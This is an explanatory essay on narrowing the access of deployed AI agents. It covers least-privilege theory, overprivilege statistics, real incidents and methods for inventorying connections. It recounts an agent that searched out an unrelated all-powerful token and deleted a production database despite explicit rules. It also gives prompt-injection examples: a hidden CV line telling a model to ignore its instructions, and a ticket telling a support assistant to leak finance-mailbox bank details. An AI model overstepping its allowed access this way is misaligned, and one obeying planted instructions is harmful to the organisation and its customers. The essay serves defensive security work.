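# Retrofitting least-privilege access onto existing AI-connected systems: finding connections, adding logs and narrowing credentials

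## What does least privilege mean for an AI system that is already running?

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or person should have only the access their work requires. Many organisations now run AI assistants that have more access than they need, usually because someone gave the assistant wide access at launch so that nothing would fail, and it was never reduced. Retrofitting least privilege means cutting that access down to what the assistant needs while keeping it working.

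The classic statement of least privilege is in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which sets out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. They wrote that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also reduces unintended interactions among privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the page.

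Two of their other principles are important for a retrofit. Under "fail-safe defaults", access starts at none and designers must justify each permission they add. Mistakes then tend to show up as wrong refusals, which people notice quickly. If designers instead start from open access and list the exceptions, mistakes tend to allow access that should be refused, and normal use may never reveal them. Under "complete mediation", the system checks authority for every access to every object, and designers distrust any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check.

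### One request through a support assistant

An invented example helps explain the terms. A company launched a customer-support assistant in 2024. A customer now writes to complain that the company charged her twice in March.

The assistant is an agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as "read ticket" or "send email". The model only produces text. Ordinary software runs each call and returns the result, and the model then picks the next call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing by this loop. Developers increasingly connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving AI applications access to tools and data.

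The first call fetches the customer's ticket. The ticketing system accepts the call because the tool presents a credential, a secret or token that proves an identity. Here the credential is a static API key, a long string unchanged since launch. The identity is the account that the assistant acts under and the receiving system recognises. Saltzer and Schroeder called this a "principal" and described it as the unit of accountability, because authorisations attach to it.

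Next the assistant looks the customer up in the company's customer database, or CRM, using an access token with full scope. A token's scope is its set of permissions, which somebody usually fixed when granting access. A permission is the right to perform one kind of action on one set of resources, so reading customer records and changing them are separate permissions.

To see the March invoices, the assistant logs in to a second database with a service account, an identity made for software. A nightly billing job uses the same login. Because the billing job has to write invoices, the assistant can write them too, and the database can't tell the two programs apart by their identity.

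The assistant finds the duplicate charge and emails the customer. It can do so because an administrator approved an OAuth grant in 2024 that covers every mailbox in the company. OAuth is a widely used protocol for delegating access without sharing a password, and a grant is a recorded consent that lets one application act in another within stated scopes.

| Receiving system | Credential | What the credential permits | What this request needed |
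|---|---|---|---|
| Ticketing system | Static API key | Reading and answering every ticket | Reading one ticket |
| CRM | Token with full scope | Reading, changing and deleting every customer record | Reading one record |
| Invoice database | Login shared with the billing job | Reading and writing all invoices | Reading one customer's invoices |
| Company email | OAuth grant over all mailboxes | Reading and sending from any mailbox | Sending one message from the support mailbox |

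Each row is a connection, meaning one route by which the assistant reaches another system, together with the credential it uses there. All four are standing access, which stays valid between tasks, so the token that can delete every customer record works even when no ticket is open. The ticketing system also keeps no audit log (a protected record of who did what to which resource, when, and with what result), so nobody can tell whether a permission there is unused or its use went unrecorded.

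### How an agent differs from other software on the same account

A nightly billing job and an AI assistant may hold the same rights in an invoice database, but the billing job is far easier to bring under least privilege because a reviewer can read its source code, list the queries it runs and work out which permissions they need. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an Android app's developer likewise chooses permissions for a fixed purpose, and an analyst can check the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed program to analyse, because it in effect writes a new one for each task.

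Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses a browser agent with GitLab, a site where programmers manage code. The developer asks the agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy for that task would let the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and would block everything else in GitLab and the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the request arrived. If the developer then asks for a summary of the issue, the right policy changes again, and by now the agent's working text contains material from a page that outsiders may have edited. Wiping that text and starting over would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Christodorescu and colleagues treat the general problem as open research. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues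 that fixed, handwritten access policies soon stop fitting, because an agent's plan changes as it learns new facts.

It is unclear what "the job" in the 1975 definition refers to. It could be the single ticket about the double charge, in which case the assistant should see one customer's record for a few minutes. It could also be everything the assistant does in a year of support work, in which case it needs to read any customer's record, because any customer might write in. The narrower reading gives much better protection but runs into the GitLab problem. The wider reading still rules out deleting customer records and reading the finance director's mail, and it seems the more realistic first target for an existing system.

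Least privilege depends on the credential as well as the list of tools. Leaving out a "delete customer" tool helps limit what the model can request, but a more general tool, such as one that runs any database query, may still let it delete customers if the credential allows it. A thief who copies the credential can also bypass the tools and do anything it permits.

The second difference from ordinary software is that text can steer an agent. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A language model predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates the developer's instructions from the material the model is working on. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model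 to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may follow that instruction. This kind of attack, in which someone plants instructions in text that the system will later process, is called indirect prompt injection.

Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, and programmers largely fixed it by sending commands and data separately. David C doubts that the same fix will ever exist for language models. Part of the difficulty, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, is that users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. An agent has to read a tool's documentation to use the tool, and an agent that summarises one issue may do well to follow its reference to another. A support assistant is especially exposed because its work consists of reading messages from strangers.

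### The confused deputy

Wide access combined with steerable behaviour creates a version of the confused deputy problem, in which someone misuses a trusted program to do what they lack the access to do themselves. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had a licence to write usage statistics in its own directory, which held the company's billing file too. When one user named the billing file for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's licence and let it overwrite the billing records.

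Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence. The compiler had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. His remedy was to combine a file's name and the right to write to it in a single object, a "capability", so that users could pass on only authority they already had.

A modern version appears in the main government guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with counterparts in the other countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency and a co-author, announced its release on 1 May 2026. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and covers building, buying and operating agents.

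In the agencies' scenario, an organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's privileges through it. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The audit logs look normal because a trusted identity performed every action.

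The agencies present this as an illustration, not a reported incident. Another of their illustrations closely resembles the invented assistant. An agent that sorts support tickets and retrieves account information keeps relying on cached authorisation decisions after an attacker has taken over a scheduling component. The attacker reaches sensitive account functions, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation was meant to prevent this reuse of old authorisation decisions.

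In the invented company, an attacker wouldn't need to compromise any component. A stranger could open a ticket with instructions for the assistant to search the finance mailbox for bank details and include them in its reply. The stranger has no account on the company's email system, but the assistant has a valid grant over every mailbox, so if the model follows the instructions, the email system will accept the request. Narrowing the grant to the support mailbox wouldn't make the model harder to fool, but it would put the finance mailbox out of reach.

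David C therefore puts more weight on limiting the consequences of deception than on preventing it. He argues that programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that an attacker may gain full use of any tool the model can call. He cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the double-charge case, the assistant would see only what that customer is entitled to see. The rule is attractive, but none of the four credentials in the example supports it.

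### Why a retrofit is harder than a fresh design

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They want each agent to have its own identity and keys, and credentials that expire when the job is done. They also recommend starting with little access and adding more as operators gain experience. In a shorter document, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, Britain's NCSC tells organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, and who can stop it.

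This advice is sensible, but much of it comes too late for an assistant that went live in 2024. Taken literally, the restriction to non-sensitive tasks would mean switching the assistant off, since it handles customer records. The company should seriously consider doing so. If it keeps the assistant, it has to reverse the agencies' approach and narrow access that is already wide, which has its own difficulties.

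Narrowing a running system's access is difficult partly because other processes depend on the same credentials. If an engineer changes the password on the shared database login, or removes its right to write invoices, the nightly billing job fails. Hardy ran into this problem at Tymshare, where the rules for opening files had grown complicated and each new restriction "broke other legitimate programs". A designer starting from scratch would create two accounts, but the engineer doing the retrofit must first discover that two programs share one, which isn't apparent from the login itself.

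The people who granted the access may also have left. The Information Age opinion piece *AI agents don't need to break in* observes that an agent inherits whatever permissions exist, "including the ones nobody remembers granting". The administrator who approved access to all mailboxes in 2024 may have planned for the assistant to answer sales enquiries too, or may have chosen the first option on the screen. Under fail-safe defaults, someone has to give a reason for each permission. In a retrofit, the permission is already there and the reason is missing, so whoever wants to remove it tends to have to justify the removal.

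Engineers changing permissions on a live service can leave the assistant with some it does not need (over-privilege) or remove some it does (under-privilege). Saltzer and Schroeder regarded a wrong refusal as the safe kind of failure because people soon detect it. On a running support desk, however, a customer detects it when a refund does not arrive, and the quickest repair is to restore the old broad token. Excess access causes no complaints until someone abuses it. The team is therefore under everyday pressure to leave access as it is, even when everyone involved agrees with the principle of least privilege.

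These difficulties largely determine the order of work. The company first finds every connection the assistant has, then makes sure each one records its use. It works out which permissions the assistant needs from those records and from the people who know the work. It replaces the broad credentials with narrower ones only after these steps, and it keeps checking afterwards because the assistant's tasks will change.

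## How much unneeded access do existing systems hold, and what harm has it done?

All four credentials in the invented example permit more than the assistant's work requires. To find out how common this is in real systems, researchers have compared programs' code with the permissions their developers declared, and a vendor has surveyed people who run AI agents. Several companies have also published accounts of incidents, which help show whether excess access caused the damage.

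### Ordinary cloud programs

*Overprivilege Analysis of Security Policies in Serverless Cloud Applications* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examines programs written for AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small pieces of code, called functions, in response to events. A function needs permission to read a database or save a file, and the developer lists these permissions in a policy. One policy can cover the whole application, giving every function the same permissions, or each function can have its own policy.

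They collected public GitHub projects that had at least ten stars (a sign of interest from other users) and used one popular deployment tool, which gave them 3,363 applications. They could analyse 789 of these, containing 1,293 functions. Most of the rest ran on other companies' clouds, used other programming languages or declared no permissions.

The tool PrivLess reads each function's source code without running it. It traces which Amazon services the function calls, looks up the permission each call requires, and compares those permissions with the developer's policy. Some needs, such as writing to a log, don't appear as calls in the code, so the tool also keeps certain declared permissions that fit what the function visibly does.

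PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 of the 789 applications, or 47.7%. The size of the excess is less clear because Yeboah-Duako and Datta give two sets of averages without reconciling them. The average application holds 418.75 permissions and needs 1.55 according to their introduction, but holds 683.37 and needs 2.40 according to their results. Dividing their reported totals (538,390 held, 1,896 needed) by the number of applications roughly matches the larger pair. Dividing by the number of functions gives about 416 and 1.5, so the smaller pair may be an average per function.

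Both pairs give a misleading picture of the typical application. The medians were 9 permissions held and 1 needed. The averages are so high because some applications use wildcards, which grant every action matching a pattern. A single wildcard can grant all of the more than one hundred actions in Amazon's file storage service. The 184 applications with wildcards held 2,878 permissions on average, while the 605 without them held about 15. By these figures, fewer than a quarter of the applications held about 98% of all the permissions in the study. Yeboah-Duako and Datta estimate that even applications without wildcards could shed about 62% of their permissions.

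The counting method also seems to enlarge the gap. In their case studies, Yeboah-Duako and Datta count a granted permission once for every function that holds it, but a needed permission once for the whole application. One photo-management application has 18 functions that each hold the same 29 permissions, which they count as 522 grants. PrivLess would leave each function with 22 of the 29, a cut of about a quarter, but they report a cut of 95.8%, from 522 to 22.

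The seven permissions PrivLess would remove from that application are for face recognition, and the tool found no code that uses them. They may be leftovers. But Yeboah-Duako and Datta say the application identifies faces with the service these permissions cover, and part of it uses a programming framework that hides calls from PrivLess. The tool may therefore have missed the calls, and if so, removing the permissions would break the application.

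A restaurant-ordering application is a clearer example of unneeded access. Of its 570 grants, 517 came from one wildcard for CodeDeploy, an Amazon service that installs new versions of software. Deployment systems need those permissions, but the functions that take orders never call CodeDeploy.

Sharing one policy among several functions made the excess worse. Yeboah-Duako and Datta put the ratio of held to needed permissions at 95.94 for applications with one shared policy and 3.60 for those with a separate policy for each function. In a small task-list application, for example, each of the five functions needs one database permission, but a shared policy gives them all the same six, so the function that lists tasks can also delete them. The login that the invented assistant shares with the billing job has the same fault.

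The counting method probably explains part of that gap, since it counts a shared permission once for every function. Only 52 applications relied entirely on separate policies, compared with 699 that had a shared one, and developers who write separate policies may be more careful in general. Splitting a shared policy should help, but there is little reason to expect a 27-fold improvement.

The figures understate the excess in one respect, because they count kinds of action and ignore how much data each action covers. Permission to read files counts once whether it covers one folder or every file in the account. In 354 of the applications, at least one permission covered every resource. This breadth matters a great deal for an office assistant, yet a count like this would be nearly the same for access to one mailbox as for access to every mailbox in a company, since both involve the same few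 actions.

Some of the unneeded permissions were dangerous in themselves. PrivLess found permissions that could help an intruder gain further privileges in 93 applications, only 19 of which needed them. Another 12 applications had permissions that an intruder could use to interfere with security monitoring, for example by switching off the Amazon audit log that investigators would later rely on. None of the 12 needed those permissions.

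The study covers open-source applications on one company's cloud. One of its case studies is a starter template, and other applications in the sample may never have handled real data. It doesn't cover AI agents, which have no fixed program for a tool like PrivLess to analyze. Still, it gives good reason to think that developers often grant too much access even when the task is fixed and the code is available to check, and they probably do no better with agents.

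### What people who run agents report

1Password, which sells software for managing passwords and other credentials, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in late May and early June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 40% of the developers said they grant agents standing access to systems and secrets, and that agents at about four in ten organisations reached data they weren't approved to access. Across the whole survey, agents accessed roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved.

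Among the developers who use agents, 33% said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to non-human identities with too much access. Some of these incidents may have involved no agent, because "non-human identities" include service accounts for ordinary software. Most respondents (71%) said their agents could reach sensitive information, but that access isn't necessarily excessive. A support assistant, for example, has to see customer records to do its job.

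The survey's findings are self-reported, and 1Password has a stake in them because it is building a product that issues credentials to agents and links each one to the person who authorised it. Respondents also may not have been able to know the answers. A network administrator in the survey said that audit trails for non-human accounts at their company were "basically nonexistent". Where that is true, an estimate of how much data the agents touched is largely a guess, and could as easily be too low as too high. The survey is reasonable evidence that many practitioners believe their agents have too much access, but showing how much excess access the agents have would take measurements from logs.

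A detailed account of an incident may show which credential was involved, what it allowed, what the task needed, and what narrower access would have changed, but incidents can't show how common excess access is.

### The deleted PocketOS database

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes how, on Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, the company he founded. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent (the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a mismatched credential, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The volume held the production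 database that customers depend on, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Nobody had given the agent a credential for this. It searched for one and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which a service appears. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had the widest scope available, covering everything in the account. The staging task needed no access to production. Crane had also given the agent explicit safety rules, but they did not stop it.

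Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that Railway offered no scoped tokens and that every token was in effect all-powerful. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but the choice wasn't obvious when they created one.

Even if Abdelwahab is right, the narrower tokens might not have prevented the database's deletion. A token limited to staging should have stopped it, but Crane wanted the token for managing domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, he needed one that worked in production. Abdelwahab describes Railway's project tokens by where they work and doesn't mention any limit on which operations they permit, so a production token might also have been able to delete databases. Crane argues that customers should be able to restrict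 tokens by operation as well, and his case supports him. Keeping the token out of files that the agent could read would also have helped.

Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a message dated 27 April that Tom's Hardware reproduced. Crane had believed that the backups were gone too, leaving only a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. The deletion still caused considerable harm. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect vehicles from rental firms that had no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

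Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the route the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. The delay would have made the mistake much less harmful, even with the unrestricted token, and it also protects customers whose software needs to delete volumes.

### The stolen Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that many companies put on their websites and can connect to other services, including Salesforce, a widely used customer database. The Record reports that an intruder had access to a GitHub account belonging to Drift's owner, Salesloft, from March to June 2025, and later reached Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens that connected Drift to customers' other services.

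Google's threat intelligence group reports in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that the thief used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025 to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. In an alert that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two services but did not indicate that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025).

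The tokens let the thief read support cases, customer accounts, user details and sales opportunities. The thief then searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other systems, which Larsen and colleagues judge was the main aim. Support cases are a good place to look because people paste credentials into them when asking for help.

It is hard to tell how much of this access was excessive, because a chatbot that tracks customer conversations needs some customer records, and Larsen and colleagues don't list the scopes each company had granted. A token that couldn't read old support cases would presumably have exposed fewer secrets. But the thief could have stolen a token limited to the access the chatbot needed just as easily, and Salesforce would have accepted it.

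The email part of the same theft shows more clearly how a narrow scope limits harm. Some customers had connected Drift to mailboxes in Google Workspace, Google's office software for organisations. On 9 August the thief used the tokens for these connections to read email from what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of accounts. The thief could reach only the accounts specifically set up to work with Drift, not others in the same company. If a customer had granted access to all its mailboxes, as the invented company did, the same theft would have exposed all of them.

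### An employee's grant to an AI office tool

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had reached some of its internal systems through a product of Context.ai, a small AI company. Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) describes the product as a consumer workspace, released in June 2025, in which AI agents helped build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" on the permissions request.

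In March 2026 Context.ai detected an intruder in its cloud environment. It later concluded that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens and had used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over a Vercel employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and then moved through internal systems to reach customers' environment variables. These are settings a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys. Vercel told the affected customers to replace their credentials immediately.

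A tool that builds presentations needs the documents its user wants to work on, and perhaps a place to save the results. The "Allow All" grant clearly went further, but neither company lists the permissions it contained or explains how a token led to control of the whole account. A narrower grant would probably have stopped the attack from going further, though it is hard to be sure without those details. Context.ai adds that Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee approve such a broad grant. Context.ai has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is useful if correct, because a company can usually change its own settings more easily than it can supervise what every employee approves.

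Vercel's protection for sensitive environment variables, a limit further along the attack chain, seems to have worked. Customers can mark a variable as sensitive, and Vercel stores its value in a form that nobody can read back. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had obtained any of those values. The marking was optional, so many secrets lacked it. Vercel has since said it will make "sensitive" the default for new variables, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

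The Hacker News quotes Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security, who sees the Drift and Vercel cases as versions of one attack, in which someone breaks into a small vendor that holds OAuth tokens for many customers and can then use all those tokens. He adds that the attacks didn't need a new technique aimed at AI. He thinks agents make the problem worse because their vendors tend to collect many broad grants and are often young companies without mature security.

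### What correctly scoped access would still allow

Excess access was clearly decisive at PocketOS, since an agent working in staging needed no access to production. It was probably decisive at Vercel too. It explains only part of the Drift thefts, because the chatbot needed some of the data that the thief took.

Some failures have little to do with excess access. The network administrator in 1Password's survey also described a major outage that began when an agent relied on an expired credential. Fewer permissions would not have prevented it, although better records might have shortened the search for the cause. By contrast, an IT manager in the same survey described an agent that drew on the wrong system because its access was too broad, which led to inaccurate reports. With narrower access, the agent would have been refused, and someone would probably have complained early on.

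Attacks through planted instructions can misuse access an agent needs as well as access it doesn't. In 1Password's survey, 47% of developers said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions hidden in a web page, document, email or tool output. Narrow permissions block such an action only if the agent's job never requires it. For example, an agent whose job includes emailing customers can still be made to send a harmful email.

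If the company in the invented example narrowed each of the support assistant's credentials to what the assistant needs over a year of support work, it would remove much more access from some connections than from others.

| Connection | Harm that narrowing would prevent | Harm that would remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ticketing system | Very little, because any ticket may come to the assistant | Reading passwords that customers have pasted into tickets |
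| CRM | Deleting customer records or making changes outside the assistant's work | Copying every customer's record |
| Invoice database | Altering invoices | Reading any customer's invoices |
| Company email | Reading the finance director's mail, or sending mail as a colleague | Reading the support mailbox and sending misleading replies from it |

The company should probably begin with the email grant, because narrowing it removes the most harm and takes away nothing the assistant uses. Narrowing the ticketing key would help much less. To reduce the harm in the last column, the company needs other measures, such as credentials that expire quickly, a cap on how many records the assistant can read in an hour, or a delay before deletions take effect. It could also limit the assistant to the customer whose ticket is open, which is the stricter reading of "the job" but much harder to build.

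The table also assumes that the company knows about all four connections. Vercel wasn't a customer of Context.ai. The connection existed because one employee had signed up for a consumer product, so a list of the AI tools Vercel had bought would not have included it.

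## How do you find every connection an AI system has?

To find every connection an AI system has, a company has to collect several partial lists, merge them, and investigate the entries that don't match. No single list contains them all. For example, an employee's OAuth grant appears in the email provider's records, while a database password may exist only in a configuration file.

The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026), written for US defence and national security networks, likewise has organisations do this search before they tighten access. They first document their data, applications, users and "non-person entities" (anything other than a person that uses the network), and add new controls only in later phases.

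Most connections leave evidence in two places. The receiving system usually records the access it grants, and the AI system has to hold a credential or fetch one. Network traffic, bills and interviews can reveal connections missing from both.

### Records of granted access

OAuth grants are a good place to start because the identity provider, the service through which staff sign in, usually lists them. Entra, Microsoft's identity provider, shows an application's permissions on two tabs. Microsoft's *Review permissions granted to enterprise applications* explains that one tab shows what administrators approved for the whole organisation and the other shows what individual users or groups approved. Reviewers need to check both, since the Vercel attack began with a grant from a single employee.

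Microsoft also warns that an application can get access by means other than these permissions. Entra has built-in roles, the Exchange mail system has its own permission scheme, and Teams has a separate form of consent. An assistant might therefore be able to read mail even if none of its OAuth permissions cover mail.

Administrators of Google's Workspace office software can download a list of the apps that have accessed company data, with each app's scopes and number of users. A new app's details typically take 24 to 48 hours to appear, and the list omits the scopes of Google's own apps. Google's help pages treat domain-wide delegation as a separate control. This feature lets an application act for any user in the company without asking each one. If the invented company uses Google Workspace, its grant over all mailboxes could well be domain-wide delegation, so an administrator should check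 both the app list and the delegation settings.

Other applications keep their own lists of connections. Okta, which sells identity software, says companies register applications and their permissions in places such as Salesforce, GitHub and the data platform Snowflake. The support assistant's CRM token would probably appear in the CRM's settings but not in the identity provider, so somebody has to check each important application.

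Cloud providers list service accounts and roles, which are sets of permissions that a program can take on when it runs. These lists show precisely what each account may do inside that cloud. They don't reliably show which program uses the account or whether that program is an AI system, and they leave out credentials for services outside that cloud, such as the ticketing key.

### Credentials on the AI system's side

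Many companies keep passwords and keys in a secret store, a protected database that programs fetch them from. The store's access rules show which programs can fetch which credentials, though they may not show what each credential permits. The store also can't track copies kept elsewhere. HashiCorp's *The top 5 sources of secret sprawl and how attackers exploit them* describes how teams that build and release software copy secrets into settings, scripts and logs over time. HashiCorp sells a secret store, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but copied passwords are a familiar reason why changing a credential breaks something unexpected.

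Engineers should also search the assistant's code and configuration for server addresses, account names and anything that looks like a key. If the system uses MCP, its configuration often already lists the MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes how users typically declare these servers in a JSON file. A server's entry may include its credentials.

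*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists different locations for these files in Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Codex, VS Code and Cursor, all inside the user's own folders. Many of these programs also read a file inside each software project. The paper's detection tool doesn't read project files, so it misses any server declared there.

An MCP server's entry in an agent's configuration may also show only part of a connection. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* explains that the credential for the underlying data can be stored on the server instead of in the agent's configuration. The agent's file would then show, for example, the address of a "customer lookup" server but not the login that server uses for the database. To find that login, an engineer has to read the server's configuration too.

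Code searches miss agents that staff assemble in a vendor's web interface, because those agents may have no code in the company's repositories. Okta separately collects agents from such platforms, including Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio. A company can do the same manually by asking each platform's administrator for a list.

### Traffic, bills and interviews

Network records show where programs connect, including places that no configuration file mentions. For an assistant on a company server, the most useful records are those of the server's outgoing connections. They show the destination and time but rarely the credential, since the traffic is normally encrypted.

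Connections are harder to find on staff laptops. Canale and Soulis point out that company network equipment can't identify which program opened a connection, misses many laptops outside the office, and detects nothing when a model runs on the laptop itself. Tools that match traffic against a catalogue, such as Microsoft's catalogue of more than 31,000 applications, also can't discover an application that isn't listed.

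Canale and Soulis tested whether software on a Windows laptop could do better at detecting agents. They ran 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads, five times each, on one machine. They compared their own tool with two simple rules that looked only for programs that held a network connection and also ran commands. The narrower rule counted only interpreters and similar programs that run scripts. Both rules wrongly flagged every "behavioural twin", a copy of an agent that talked to an ordinary service instead of an AI model. Their tool, which also identified the remote service, flagged none of the twins and detected every agent in most runs.

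The test is small, and the tool's designers built it, so it can't show how many agents the tool would find in a real company. Its most useful result for an inventory is that about one scan in three detected an agent that ran only intermittently. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance, ten scans would all miss the agent less than 2% of the time. But scans that always start on the hour could all miss an agent that runs for a minute at half past, so scan times should vary.

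Staff expense claims and bills from AI vendors and cloud providers can reveal systems that never went through the IT department. A usage charge may also list the project or key that incurred it. However, bills show little about what an AI system can reach, and free products don't generate any. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 70% of those who used AI at work used free public tools.

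In the same survey, 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI. Interviews will probably work better if the company says that it wants an accurate list and won't punish people for what they disclose. System owners can explain why a connection exists, which other programs depend on it, and which jobs run only at year-end. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief at the data company Immuta, says he first asks which identity an agent uses and whether that identity belongs to the agent or to a user. He also recommends involving the people responsible for the data, because security staff often don't know whether a task needs a particular dataset.

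### Merging the lists

The same connection may now appear in several lists under different names. The company can reconcile them in five steps:

1. **Collect.** Save each list with its date and origin. Include ordinary programs as well as AI systems, since otherwise nobody will notice that the billing job shares the assistant's database login.
2. **Normalise.** Give each system one name, so that "Customer DB" on a bill and a web address in a configuration file become the same CRM. For secrets, store a keyed fingerprint, a code computed from the secret and a separate key. Identical secrets then produce identical codes, and nobody has to paste passwords into a spreadsheet.
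3. **Match on credential and destination.** Matching on the destination alone would merge the assistant's CRM token with the sales team's. Matching on the credential alone could hide the fact that one key opens two systems. If two programs use the same credential at the same destination, list both programs under it.
4. **Name an owner.** This should be a person who can explain the connection and agree to changes, not a department or a shared mailbox.
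5. **Mark the unmatched.** Keep every entry that appears on only one side, with a note of what is missing.

Some connections have no credential to match. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 3,233 servers, or 40.55% of those it validated, let anyone use their tools without logging in. Another 29% used static tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. A company's own servers may be better protected, but the inventory still needs to cover any open ones. The team can match these connections by destination and calling program, and write "none" under credential.

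An entry can be unmatched without being a mistake. A grant that matches no known program may be left over from an abandoned trial, or it may belong to a program nobody has found yet. A key in the assistant's configuration that matches no grant may have expired, or it may belong to a system that doesn't list its keys. The owner of the receiving system can often tell which explanation is right.

Software can do part of this work. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a program that reads activity records from AI systems and compares each system's identifier with a register. If there is no match, it creates an entry marked "pending review" and asks an administrator to assign an owner and a risk level. The program can find only systems that already send it activity records, so it would miss an assistant that nobody had set up to send them.

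The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in a trusted register, and regularly comparing that register with the agents actually running. A company should aim for this once its inventory is finished. Applying the rule on the first day of a retrofit could cut off a billing job or another program that the search had missed.

### Estimating what the search missed

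The overlap between two lists can help estimate how many connections are on neither. Suppose the company widens its search from the support assistant to all its AI systems. Engineers find 40 connections in code and configuration. Interviews with owners turn up 30, and 24 of those are also on the engineers' list. The company now knows of 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 connections.

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch has marks. The connections work the same way. The interviews produced 24 of the engineers' 40 connections, or 60%. If interviews reveal 60% of all connections, then the 30 they produced are 60% of the total, and the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. In general:

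estimated total = (number on the first list × number on the second list) ÷ number on both

Here that gives (40 × 30) ÷ 24 = 50, so about four connections remain unknown. Even if the method's assumptions hold, random error means the true total could be anywhere from 46 to roughly 55.

The main assumption is that being on one list makes a connection neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is doubtful here because an owner who is asked for a system's connections may open its configuration file and report the same ones the engineers found. Both routes are also more likely to find well-documented connections than a key that someone pasted into a forgotten script.

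A different total could produce the same lists. Suppose the company has 80 connections, and 30 of them are where neither engineers nor owners would think to look. Engineers find 80% of the other 50, which is 40, and the interviews produce 60% of the same 50, which is 30. About 24 appear on both lists. The formula still gives 50, which is 30 too few. When two searches tend to find the same connections, their large overlap makes the estimate too low, so the search looks more complete than it is.

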